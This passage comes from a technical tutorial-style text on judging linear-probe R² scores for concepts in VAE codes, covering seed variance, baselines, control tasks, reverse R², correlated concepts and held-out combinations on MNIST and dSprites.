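The scores for area and scale each barely changed between runs, so the 0.14 gap between them is unlikely to be due to the random seed. The gap is also consistent with the earlier point that area depends on shape as well as scale. The 0.05 gap between horizontal and vertical position could be due to the seed, because it is only half the standard deviation for vertical position.

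The scores for vertical position also vary more than their average suggests. No R² can exceed 1, so three scores with a mean of 0.909 and a standard deviation of 0.103 must include one below 0.8 and two above 0.9. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported either that the code captures vertical position almost perfectly or that it misses a fifth of the variance. When there are only a few seeds, listing the score for each one makes this variation visible.

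Refitting the probe on new random splits of the images takes less compute than retraining the VAE, but cannot replace it. The spread in R² over splits reflects only the choice of images, and with thousands of images it may be a few thousandths. The standard deviation of 0.103 for vertical position comes from differences between the VAEs.

Choosing the best seed after looking at the scores is also misleading. Locatello and colleagues object that a good score from one selected setting and seed shows only that a good model exists, not how to find one without the concept labels.

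More seeds give a more precise estimate of how much the scores vary. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three seeds is uncertain by about half its own value, and one from ten seeds by about a quarter.

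## Comparing the score with pixels and untrained encoders

If ink area means the total intensity of an MNIST image, a linear probe on the raw pixels can predict it perfectly by giving each of the 784 pixels a weight of 1. An R² of 0.9 for ink area from a VAE's code is therefore no evidence that training made the concept easier to read. To find out what training contributed, a researcher has to compare that score with the scores of probes on the raw pixels and on an untrained encoder's code.

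### Concepts that are almost linear in the pixels

A linear probe can also read slant almost directly from the pixels. The slant formula divides the moment S₁₂ by the moment S₂₂, and each moment multiplies every pixel's intensity by a factor that depends on where the pixel lies relative to the centre of the ink. In MNIST, each digit's centre of mass is at the middle of the image, so these factors are the same for every digit, apart from rounding, and both moments are weighted sums of the pixels.

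Their ratio is not a weighted sum, which costs the probe some accuracy. A thick digit has a larger S₁₂ than a thin digit with the same slant, because it has more ink. Suppose that the slope −S₁₂/S₂₂ averages 0 and is independent of S₂₂, and that the standard deviation of S₂₂ is 30% of its mean. A probe that uses only S₁₂ then predicts the slope with

R² = 1/(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92.

A probe on all the pixels can do at least as well. Taking the arctangent changes little at the angles of ordinary handwriting.

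The same reasoning applies to position in dSprites. Multiplying each pixel by its column number, counted from the middle of the image, and adding the results gives the shape's area times its horizontal position. For a single shape across the six scales, this sum predicts the horizontal position with an R² of 0.84.

Thickness is harder to read from pixels. Ink area is roughly stroke length times thickness, so a long thin stroke can have as much ink as a short thick one. If length and thickness vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 25% of its mean, ink area explains only 48% of the variance in thickness. Other weightings of the pixels may do better, but no fixed weighting measures a stroke's width regardless of its position.

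Castro and colleagues trained four models, none of them a linear regression, to predict thickness from raw pixels. The models' typical errors ranged from 0.279 to 0.467 pixels. The convolutional network did best, which Castro and colleagues attribute to the need for "some awareness of local geometry".

Converting these errors to R² depends on which digits were used. Two thirds of the dataset consisted of digits made about 70% thinner or 100% thicker. A 3-pixel stroke would become about 0.9 or 6 pixels thick, so the standard deviation of thickness could be around 2 pixels. The errors would then correspond to R² values between 0.95 and 0.98. On plain digits with a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels, errors of the same size would give only 0.66 to 0.88. A researcher who probes a VAE trained on plain MNIST therefore needs to fit a new pixel baseline on plain MNIST.

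### What each comparison isolates

Four comparisons are useful, and each rules out a different explanation of a high score.

| Comparison | What it means if the trained code scores higher |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The encoder made the concept more nearly linear than it was in the image |
| As many principal components as the code has coordinates | The code keeps more of the concept, in linear form, than a standard linear compression of the same size |
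| Untrained encoder of the same architecture | Training, and not the architecture alone, made the concept readable |
| Shuffled labels | The score does not come from fitting noise |

**Raw pixels.** A pixel probe has 784 inputs, while a probe on a VAE's code may have ten. A lower score for the code doesn't mean the VAE failed, because the code may have kept most of the information about the concept while discarding most of the image. The pixel probe also has more weights to fit, so it needs a larger fitting set or a ridge penalty.

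Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear method of compression. The first component is the weighted sum of pixels with the greatest variance when the overall size of the weights is fixed. Each later component has the greatest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components. The first ten components allow reconstruction with the smallest squared error of any linear compression to ten numbers, so they are a natural baseline for a VAE with ten coordinates.

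Because PCA components are uncorrelated, the R² of a linear probe on them is the sum of the squared correlations between the concept and each component. If slant has correlations of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 with three components and none with the other seven, the score is 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.74. A VAE that scores 0.90 is then 0.16 above PCA. PCA can miss a concept that is a perfectly linear function of the pixels if that concept accounts for little of the variance in the images.

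*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* gives another reason for this comparison, because it argues that the independent noise on each coordinate steers a VAE towards principal directions. Higgins and colleagues used PCA and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, among the baselines for their disentanglement score. They warned that the directions these methods find do not generally match the factors that generated the data.

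The untrained encoder baseline uses the same network with its random starting weights. It needs several seeds. Scale also matters, because with common initializations the encoder produces means close to 0 and standard deviations close to 1 for every image. A rule that drops inactive coordinates could then drop all ten and leave nothing to probe. A fairer baseline uses the mean codes of all ten coordinates and a regression without a penalty.

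An untrained encoder will usually score near 0 on sampled codes because the noise is much larger than the variation in the means. If the trained encoder scores higher than the untrained one on sampled codes but not on mean codes, training has strengthened the signal relative to the noise without making the concept more linear.

In the shuffled-label check, the researcher randomly reassigns the measured values among the images and fits the probe again. With ten coordinates and 6,000 fitting images, R² on test images should be within a few thousandths of 0. The check is more useful for the pixel probe, where shuffled labels would give an R² of up to 0.13 if the researcher accidentally scored the probe on the 6,000 images used to fit it.

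The differences are easier to judge as changes in unexplained variance. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the unexplained variance, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces it by a tenth. All the probes should be tested on the same images, so that an unusually difficult test set affects every score.

### Control tasks in language models

Research on language has used a more elaborate control that is related to shuffling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

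| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predicted parts of speech almost equally well, but the neural network was much better at memorising. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode them, which supports using a linear probe. The linear probe's memorising score, 71.2%, is still high because most words in the test sentences also appeared in the training sentences.

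A control task can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Later work disputed how to interpret these scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that the random task is unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed language model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity.

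This dispute matters less for a regression on ten coordinates. Shuffling gives each image its own random value, so nothing learned from the fitting images carries over to the test images. The regression's eleven fitted numbers are also too few to fit thousands of random values. For a small VAE, the pixel, PCA and untrained baselines are much more informative than shuffled labels.

### Why random features can be enough

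An untrained network sometimes scores well simply because it has many outputs. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argue this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, relying on an older mathematical result about random features, which are functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters.

Let ψ(x; ω) be such a feature, for example a cosine of the pixel values with random frequencies and a random phase ω. Suppose that the concept can be written as a weighted average over all possible features:

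c(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)].

The function β gives the weight of each feature. These weights are moderate for a concept that changes smoothly with the image and very large for an erratic one. If we draw d features at random and give feature i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, the weighted sum is an average of d independent terms, each with an expected value equal to the concept. Like the error of any sample mean, its error shrinks as d grows.

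If no feature exceeds K in size and the mean square of β is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. For k concepts together, the bound is k times as large. It follows that the total error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ).

Suppose a single concept has variance 1, K is 1 and B is 3. With 1,000 random features, the bound on the expected squared error is 0.009, so a suitable linear probe has an average R² of at least 0.991, even though the features are untrained and have no special connection to the concept. With ten features, the bound is 0.9, which guarantees an average R² of only 0.1.

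### Reverse R² and its ceiling

A concept can be perfectly readable while taking up very little of the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much it takes up by turning the regression around. Let c now be the list of all the measured concepts. A linear regression predicts the whole code z from c, and

reverse R² = 1 − E‖z − Wc − m‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖²,

where W and m are the fitted weights and constants. This is the share of the code's total variance that the concepts explain linearly. The usual score, from code to concept, is the forward R².

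Reverse R² often cannot reach 1, because a few concepts cannot account for a code that varies in many directions. If r concepts are linearly independent, the regression's predictions vary in at most r directions. No r directions contain more variance than the first r principal components of the code. With λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d as the variances of those components, the ceiling is therefore

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d).

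The table shows three codes, each with ten uncorrelated coordinates. In every code, three independent concepts occupy one coordinate each, so the forward R² is always 1.

| Variance of the three concept coordinates | Variance of the other seven | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Reverse R² ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

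The reverse R² of 0.3 in the first row is the highest possible value, though it may look low. In the second row, the concepts occupy the three directions with the least variance, so the score is only a quarter of its maximum. The third row shows a VAE with seven inactive coordinates. Standardising its mean codes would make it identical to the first row, so reverse R² should be computed from raw mean codes.

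Rotating the code does not change the reverse R² or its ceiling, because rotation preserves squared distances and total variance. The reverse R² therefore cannot show whether any concept has its own coordinate, and neither can the forward R² of a probe on the whole code.

### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested these ideas in a simulation. They drew two hidden quantities uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result into small networks with 4 to 1,024 outputs. They left some networks untrained and trained others to predict the two quantities through a linear readout.

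The forward R² of the untrained networks rose with the number of outputs. At about 100 outputs it was close to 1 and no longer distinguished them from trained networks. Their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2, whereas the theory predicts a fall towards 0. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this difference to the finite size of the networks. The 256 cosines may also contribute to it, since the two hidden quantities already explain 24.5% of their variance linearly.

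Among the trained networks with 1,024 outputs, the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it, although the forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. If a quantity accounts for little of the outputs' variance, the readout needs large weights to recover it. Penalising those weights pushes the network to give the quantity a larger share of the variance. A VAE has a related pressure, because its decoder can use a coordinate only if the coordinate varies more than its own noise.

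### Trained and untrained vision transformers

The next experiments used large vision networks. The main network was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, which represents each image as 768 numbers. On SVG-World, the set of computer-drawn scenes in two styles, the probes predicted 12 positions of people and animals. With a fixed ridge penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy.

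Much of that gap came from the penalty. The untrained networks' outputs had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty shrank their predictions much more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while the trained score rose only to 0.91. A badly chosen penalty can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of training in such a comparison.

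They also fitted probes to the raw pixels, after shrinking the images to 32 by 32. The table adds three standard benchmarks: dSprites, 3D Shapes (an object in a coloured room) and MPI3D-realistic (rendered images of a robotic arm).

| Dataset | Raw pixels | Trained DINOv3-B/16 | Untrained DINOv3-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| dSprites | 0.496 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
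| MPI3D-realistic | 0.636 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The trained network scores higher than raw pixels only on MPI3D-realistic. On dSprites, it scores far higher than its untrained copy, but raw pixels score higher still, so the factors were easier to read before the network processed the image. On 3D Shapes, training made no difference to the average score. With a different architecture, the untrained network can even score higher than the trained one. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.95 on SVG-World untrained and 0.93 trained.

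The dSprites scores are low partly because of how the researchers encoded rotation. The probes predicted five values: scale, two positions, and the sine and cosine of the angle. Half a turn leaves a square or an ellipse looking the same but reverses the sign of both the sine and the cosine. A probe can therefore realistically predict the sine and cosine only for hearts, which make up a third of the images. If all five values count equally, even an excellent encoder would average about 0.73.

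On SVG-World, reverse R² was clearly higher for trained transformers than for untrained ones. For DINOv3-B/16, it was 0.18 after training and 0.02 before. In one of the two visual styles, these values were 35% and 5% of the ceiling. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%. The measured concepts thus accounted for a larger share of the variance in trained networks than in untrained ones, but still for less than half.

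Better decoding did not always come with a higher reverse R². From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger network can represent many things besides the 12 positions, so a lower reverse R² is not necessarily a flaw.

Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes in one visual style and tested them in the other. For DINOv3-B/16, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and for the untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so training still gave an advantage in the new style. But for the transformer CLIP-B/16, the correlation in the new style was barely higher with training (0.34) than without (0.31).

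On dSprites, the reverse R² ranked the trained and untrained versions of DINOv3-B/16 in the wrong order, with 0.09 for the trained network and 0.61 for the untrained one. The untrained outputs varied almost entirely in one or two directions, and most of that variation was linear in the factors. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position, scale and colour account for much of the pixel variance in pictures of a single object on a plain background. A random network that stays close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² without having learned anything. For this reason, they do not treat a high value as proof that the chosen concepts dominate a representation, though they do treat a low value as evidence against it.

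The result also depends on how the factors are encoded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network led by 0.56 in reverse R² when a sine and a cosine represented each of the three hues (floor, wall and object), but trailed by 0.08 when every factor, including each hue, was a single number.

### What carries over to a code with ten coordinates

None of these experiments used a VAE. The argument that a probe can score well by combining many random features is weak for a code with ten coordinates, since even 768 untrained outputs did not match the trained network on SVG-World. A high score from ten coordinates must therefore have another explanation, which may be training or the simplicity of the images.

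If the images vary equally in D independent directions, ten random weighted sums of the pixels capture on average 10/D of the variance of any concept that is linear in the pixels. The average R² is therefore 0.1 when D = 100 and 0.5 when D = 20. Real images vary more in some directions than others, and a random sum mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. If ink area is one of those, an untrained encoder with ten outputs may predict it well.

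Probes on digits and sprites still need the untrained baseline even though the code is short, and its score should be reported separately for each concept. On SVG-World, training helped most with the small animals, whose positions affect few pixels. An average over concepts could hide a similar pattern in a VAE, where training might greatly improve the score for thickness but not the score for ink area.

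### Probes on the VAEs of image generators

Large codes are common in image generators. A latent diffusion model creates a picture by gradually removing noise from a VAE's code, which the VAE's decoder then turns into pixels. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Semantic-Disentangled VAE*, Page, Niu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to study which VAEs suit latent diffusion. A typical VAE in their experiments turns a 256-by-256 image into a 16-by-16 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 8,192 numbers.

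They flattened the grid into one vector and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of faces (CelebA), clothes (DeepFashion) and animals (AwA). The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes that the classifier finds. The last column gives the FID of the images generated with each VAE, which measures how much their statistics differ from those of real images (lower is better).

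| VAE | CelebA | DeepFashion | AwA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-VAE | 0.622 | 0.079 | 0.557 | 17.43 |
| VA-VAE | 0.635 | 0.109 | 0.595 | 11.40 |
| E2E-VAE | 0.644 | 0.118 | 0.644 | 8.96 |
| Send-VAE (their own) | 0.665 | 0.139 | 0.662 | 7.57 |

The order is the same in every column. In a comparison of six VAEs, the correlation between a related attribute score and FID was −0.957. With only six points, that estimate is quite uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to −0.995. Even this interval treats the VAEs as independent, although Send-VAE started from the weights of VA-VAE.

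Page and colleagues compared only trained VAEs with each other and reported no scores for raw pixels, untrained encoders or shuffled labels. Their ranking doesn't depend on those baselines, because any advantage that all the VAEs share cancels out. The individual scores are harder to interpret, because an F1 of 0.665 on CelebA could be far above the score for raw pixels or barely above it. With thousands of latent values, the random-features argument also applies again. Page and colleagues also treat the scores as a measure of "semantic disentanglement", but a linear classifier on the whole code would do equally well if the code were rotated.

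Another problem arises when the probe receives other features along with the VAE's latents. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some earlier evaluations joined the latents to features from DINO, a separately trained vision network, before fitting the probe. Its own probes use the latents alone. DINO's features can already predict image classes well, so a score for the combined vector is weak evidence about the VAE unless it is compared with the score for DINO's features alone.

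## Concepts that vary together or follow the digit class

A probe can predict a concept that the code does not contain if the code contains something correlated with it. Suppose that size and stroke thickness have a correlation of 0.8, and that the code contains thickness exactly and nothing else. The best linear prediction of standardised size is then 0.8 times standardised thickness, and the score for size is

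R² = 0.8² = 0.64.

The shuffled-label check does not reveal this problem because shuffling the sizes also removes their correlation with thickness. Some definitions of size, such as ink area, make the correlation almost unavoidable.

### Digit identity as a predictor

The digit class can have the same effect. A handwritten 1 is usually narrower than other digits and has a shorter stroke, so a code that identifies 1s also partly predicts width and stroke length. Castro and colleagues saw this in an InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network with an extra network that infers a code from each image. One category of its code corresponded to the digit 1 and was associated with narrow shapes and short strokes.

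If a code contains only the digit's identity, the best prediction for each image is the average of the concept for that digit. With pₖ as the share of images that show digit k, mₖ as the concept's average for that digit and m as the overall average, the score is

R² = Σₖ pₖ(mₖ − m)² / total variance.

If 30% of a concept's variance lies between digits, a probe can score 0.30 without any information about how one 3 differs from another. Reaching the full 0.30 generally requires at least nine coordinates, because a weighted sum of them must be able to take any ten values for the ten digits. With fewer coordinates, 0.30 is an upper limit on the score from the digit class alone.

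A researcher can calculate the share of a concept's variance that the digit label explains without a VAE, by regressing the concept on ten indicators, one for each digit. If that share is 0.30, a probe score of 0.35 is weak evidence that the code contains anything about the concept beyond digit identity.

### Correlation in the training images

Correlations in the images used to train the VAE can change the code itself. The standard normal prior treats the coordinates as independent. If size and thickness each had a coordinate, codes drawn from the prior would produce thick small digits as often as thick large ones, although thick small digits are rare in the training images. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution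 of data with correlated factors only if its code is entangled.

They then tested six kinds of VAE on images with one correlated pair of factors. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models. The table gives their entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. The spread σ is the typical distance from a perfect linear relation, as a fraction of the factors' range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

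| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (3D Shapes) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robotic arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes but modest on the other two datasets. In the 3D Shapes models with strongly correlated factors, two coordinates typically encoded both factors, one following the main line of the correlation and the other the smaller variation across it.

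A probe on the whole code can still separate two such mixtures, so its R² need not fall. But the VAE may drop the second coordinate to reduce the KL penalty. With a correlation of 0.8, the sum of standardised size and thickness accounts for 90% of their combined variance, and the difference for only 10%. A code that contains just the sum gives an R² of 0.90 for both size and thickness, although it can't distinguish a thick small digit from a thin large one.

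Träuble and colleagues also repaired trained models with a few labels. They fitted a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the two factors and replaced the coordinates with its predictions. With 100 labels, the score for the strongest correlation on 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17, so the separate factors were still partly recoverable from the code.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller effect for a training objective that rewards valid combinations of factors without requiring the factors to be independent. With one to three correlated pairs in 3D Shapes, the average score on a standard disentanglement measure fell from 0.837 to about 0.80, a drop smaller than the variation between the three seeds. However, Träuble and colleagues found that measures averaged over all factors can miss the entanglement of one pair,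 so this score doesn't establish how well the method separated the correlated factors.

### Correlation in the probe's images

Correlations in the images used for probing can change the score without changing the code. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this with VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, trained to recognise skin cancer. None of its training images contained the artificial microscope-lens border that they later added to the probe's images. As they increased the correlation between this border and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the border rose, although the network did not change. The network had learned to recognise melanoma, which increasingly predicted the border.

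Probes on language models show a similar effect. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, fitted 70 linear probes to the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the fitting data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. The best probe ranked a random surgeon above a random nurse 99.8% of the time, and 65 probes were statistically equivalent to it. Klein then changed only the gender of the person in each biography. Among these equivalent probes, the change moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores.

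Klein also tested whether such reliance requires a natural association. Writers of ordinary product reviews refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative ones. When Klein selected reviews so that first-person wording was strongly correlated with sentiment, adding or removing that wording moved the sentiment scores of the equally accurate Qwen probes by 11% to 22% of the gap. When the fitting data had no such correlation, the average shift for accurate probes was at most 8% in either direction, so the selected data produced most of the reliance.

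Least squares has a similar weakness when the code represents a concept imprecisely. Suppose one coordinate equals standardised size plus noise with a variance of 0.5625, and another equals thickness exactly. If size and thickness have a correlation of 0.8, the best probe for size gives the noisy size coordinate a weight of 0.39 and thickness 0.49. It scores 0.78, whereas a probe on the size coordinate alone scores 0.64. Without the noise, thickness would get no weight.

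How much correlation between concepts a probe tolerates depends on how precisely the code represents the concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, performed steadily until the correlation between two concepts in the fitting data reached about 0.5, then got worse. Their generated sentences clearly marked concepts such as tense and sentiment, so 0.5 is not a safe threshold for a concept that a VAE encodes poorly.

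### Comparing the code with the other concepts

One remedy is to measure what the code adds to the other concepts.

1. Fit a regression that predicts size from the other measured concepts and the ten digit indicators, and compute R² on test images.
2. Fit a second regression with the same inputs plus the code.
3. Report both scores and the difference between them, which is the gain in R².

Dividing the gain by one minus the first score gives the partial R², the share of the remaining variance that the code explains. The table shows the results of this procedure for four simple codes, with thickness as the only other concept. Thickness alone scores 0.64.

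| The code contains | R² from the code | R² from thickness and the code | Gain | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Size with noise | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Size exactly | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| The sum of size and thickness | 0.90 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

The first two codes have the same ordinary score, and only the gain distinguishes them. But a code can encode size reasonably well and still have a small gain, because the gain also removes real signal. The second code predicts 64% of the variance in size and contains no information about thickness beyond what is part of size, yet its gain is only 0.14.

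The last row shows the opposite error. The code contains only the sum of size and thickness, but the second regression can subtract the measured thickness and recover size perfectly. A researcher can detect this by grouping the test digits into narrow size ranges and checking whether the original probe's prediction still changes with thickness within each range. When the code contains only the sum, a digit one standard deviation thicker than another of the same size gets a predicted size half a standard deviation larger.

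Errors in measuring the other concepts can also create a gain. If measurement error makes up 20% of the variance in measured thickness, measured thickness alone scores 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51. A code that contains the true thickness and no other information about size scores 0.64, a gain of 0.13. A curved relation between size and thickness can also create a gain. The researcher can reduce this effect by adding squares and products of the other concepts to both regressions.

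Rane and colleagues tested a related partial R² on small convolutional networks, though they predicted the network's layers from the concepts rather than the reverse. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concepts, as measured by a linear probe, rose by a factor of 8 to 12. Partial R² showed no such rise, but it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy of their own method with a few hundred. With five handwriting measurements and a code of ten numbers, 10,000 images should be ample.

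The researcher can also remove the direction of the unwanted concept from the code before fitting the probe. Removing everything that thickness predicts linearly leaves only 36% of the variance in size. Klein limited this loss by estimating the direction of gender separately among surgeons and among nurses. Removing that direction reduced the effect of a gender edit from 22% of the gap to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

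### Scoring within digits and on a new digit

The researcher can remove the effect of digit identity by fitting and scoring a separate probe for each digit. R² then compares the probe's errors with the concept's variance among images of that digit, so a code that encodes only the digit class scores about 0.

The correction can be large. Suppose that 30% of a concept's variance lies between digits, and that a probe on all digits has an R² of 0.44. Its error is then 0.56 of the total variance. If the probe correctly predicts the concept's average for each digit, all of that error lies within digits, where the variance is 0.70 of the total, so its R² within digits is 1 − 0.56/0.70, or 0.20.

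Probes fitted separately to each digit may use different directions. If a coordinate rises with size among the 3s and falls with size among the 7s, each probe can score 1 even though no single direction encodes size for both. The researcher should also subtract each digit's average from the concept and the code, and fit one common probe to what remains.

Within-digit scores also discard real differences between digits. A 1 is narrower than a 0, and a code that encodes width should reflect this. Variance is smaller within digits, so measurement error makes up a larger share of it and the highest possible score falls. The digit label also does not capture every change of form. Some writers put a bar through the 7, for example, and a probe could predict the width of a 7 partly by detecting the bar.

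A harder test is to fit the probe on nine digits, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for every digit. A probe that has learned only the concept's average value for each of the nine digits has no information about how images of the tenth differ from each other.

The probe's constant is often wrong for the new digit. Suppose the probe would have an R² of 0.9 with the right constant, but its predictions are all too high by 1.2 times the concept's standard deviation for that digit. R² is then 0.9 − 1.44 = −0.54, while the squared correlation is still about 0.9. Reporting both R² and the squared correlation shows that the probe's direction carries over to the new digit but its constant does not. An average over the ten tests can also hide large differences between digits, since a 9 closely resembles a 4 but a 1 doesn't closely resemble any other digit.

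### Holding out combinations

The researcher can test a pair of concepts more directly by trying the probe on combinations it has not seen. For thickness and size, the researcher divides each into quarters, giving 16 combinations, fits the probe on all digits except the thick, small ones, and then tests it on those. If the code contains only thickness, the probe will predict that these digits are large. The held-out digits have a narrow range of sizes, so R² could be low even if the predictions are accurate. The researcher should therefore report the average squared error on these digits next to the error on familiar combinations.

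There may be few small, thick digits. If size and thickness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, only about 16 of 10,000 digits are in both the smallest quarter and the thickest quarter, compared with 625 if there is no correlation.

Whether the VAE was trained on the held-out combinations also matters. If only the probe's fitting set lacks them, the test evaluates the probe, but if the VAE's training set lacks them too, the encoder may misplace those images in latent space.

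Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found such encoder errors in VAEs and Wasserstein autoencoders, a related type of model. To obtain highly disentangled codes, they trained the models to combine properties of two images. The training images from dSprites included squares on the left and other shapes on both sides, but no squares on the right. When given a square on the right, the encoder produced a code shifted towards those of familiar combinations, and the rebuilt image typically showed another shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. Encoders trained directly to output the true factors made similar errors.

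The models did succeed with unseen combinations of floor colour and wall colour. Montero and colleagues explain that these factors affect separate pixels, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. Thickness and size also affect the same pixels, so thick, small digits may be difficult.

Träuble and colleagues got a more favourable result with one of their 3D Shapes models. It reconstructed images with combinations of object size and viewing angle that never occurred in training, and the codes for those images extended the pattern already present in the training images' codes. Size and viewing angle both affect the object's pixels, so shared pixels do not always cause failure. They report similar patterns in the codes of other models, but shape was not among the factors they correlated.

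Work on larger image models suggests that the variety of combinations matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on selected combinations of two concepts and tested them on the rest. Adding more images of the same combinations did not help, but adding new values and combinations did. They also proved that two combinations per value are enough to generalize to the rest if each image's representation is the sum of one vector per concept. Holding out a few of the 16 combinations at a time is therefore better for a digit probe than removing every thick digit that isn't large.

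Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, applied linear probes to pretrained CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. On dSprites and other datasets, they fitted the probes on 10% of all combinations of concept values and tested them on others. Probes predicted unseen combinations more accurately in models whose representations were closer to a sum of per-concept components. A random 10% still pairs most values with many others, so this test is easier than holding out a whole region, such as all squares on the right. Probes can also be tested, as in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, on a change of visual style.

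### Testing on independent concepts

The most direct remedy is to probe images in which the concepts vary independently. dSprites contains every combination of its five factors exactly once, so the factors are uncorrelated in the full set. For handwriting, Castro and colleagues randomly mixed plain, thinned and thickened digits, which makes thickness largely independent of the other properties.

The researcher can apply the old probe to the independent images to measure how much it depended on the correlation, or fit a new probe to them to measure how well the code encodes size. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the old probe has an R² of −0.64 on a code that contains only thickness, because thickness no longer predicts size, and a new probe has an R² of 0. On the code that contains noisy size and exact thickness, the old probe scores 0.30 and a new one 0.64.

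Castro and colleagues found that thicker digits also tended to be taller in their mixed set, so thickness and height were not completely independent. This is expected because thickening a stroke extends its outer edge.

Altered digits may also be unlike anything in the VAE's training set. Castro and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder only on digits thinner than 3 pixels, and it consistently rebuilt thick digits as thinner than they were. A probe could therefore score poorly on thickened digits because the images are unfamiliar to the VAE, not because the VAE lacks the concept. Adding altered digits to the training set avoids this problem, but the probe then tests a different VAE, trained on data with weaker correlations.

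## What a high score says about the latent axes

If a probe for thickness scores close to 1 even on digits whose thickness varies independently of everything else, the code encodes thickness linearly. But the score does not indicate whether thickness has its own coordinate, because a least-squares probe on the whole code gets the same R² whichever way the axes point.

### Why the full score does not depend on the axes

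Take a code z with d coordinates and an invertible d × d matrix A, and let z′ = Az be a new code. The matrix may rotate the old code, stretch it, or do both. A probe on z predicts wᵀz + b. Now give a probe on z′ the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the same constant. Its prediction is

w′ᵀz′ + b = wᵀA⁻¹Az + b = wᵀz + b.

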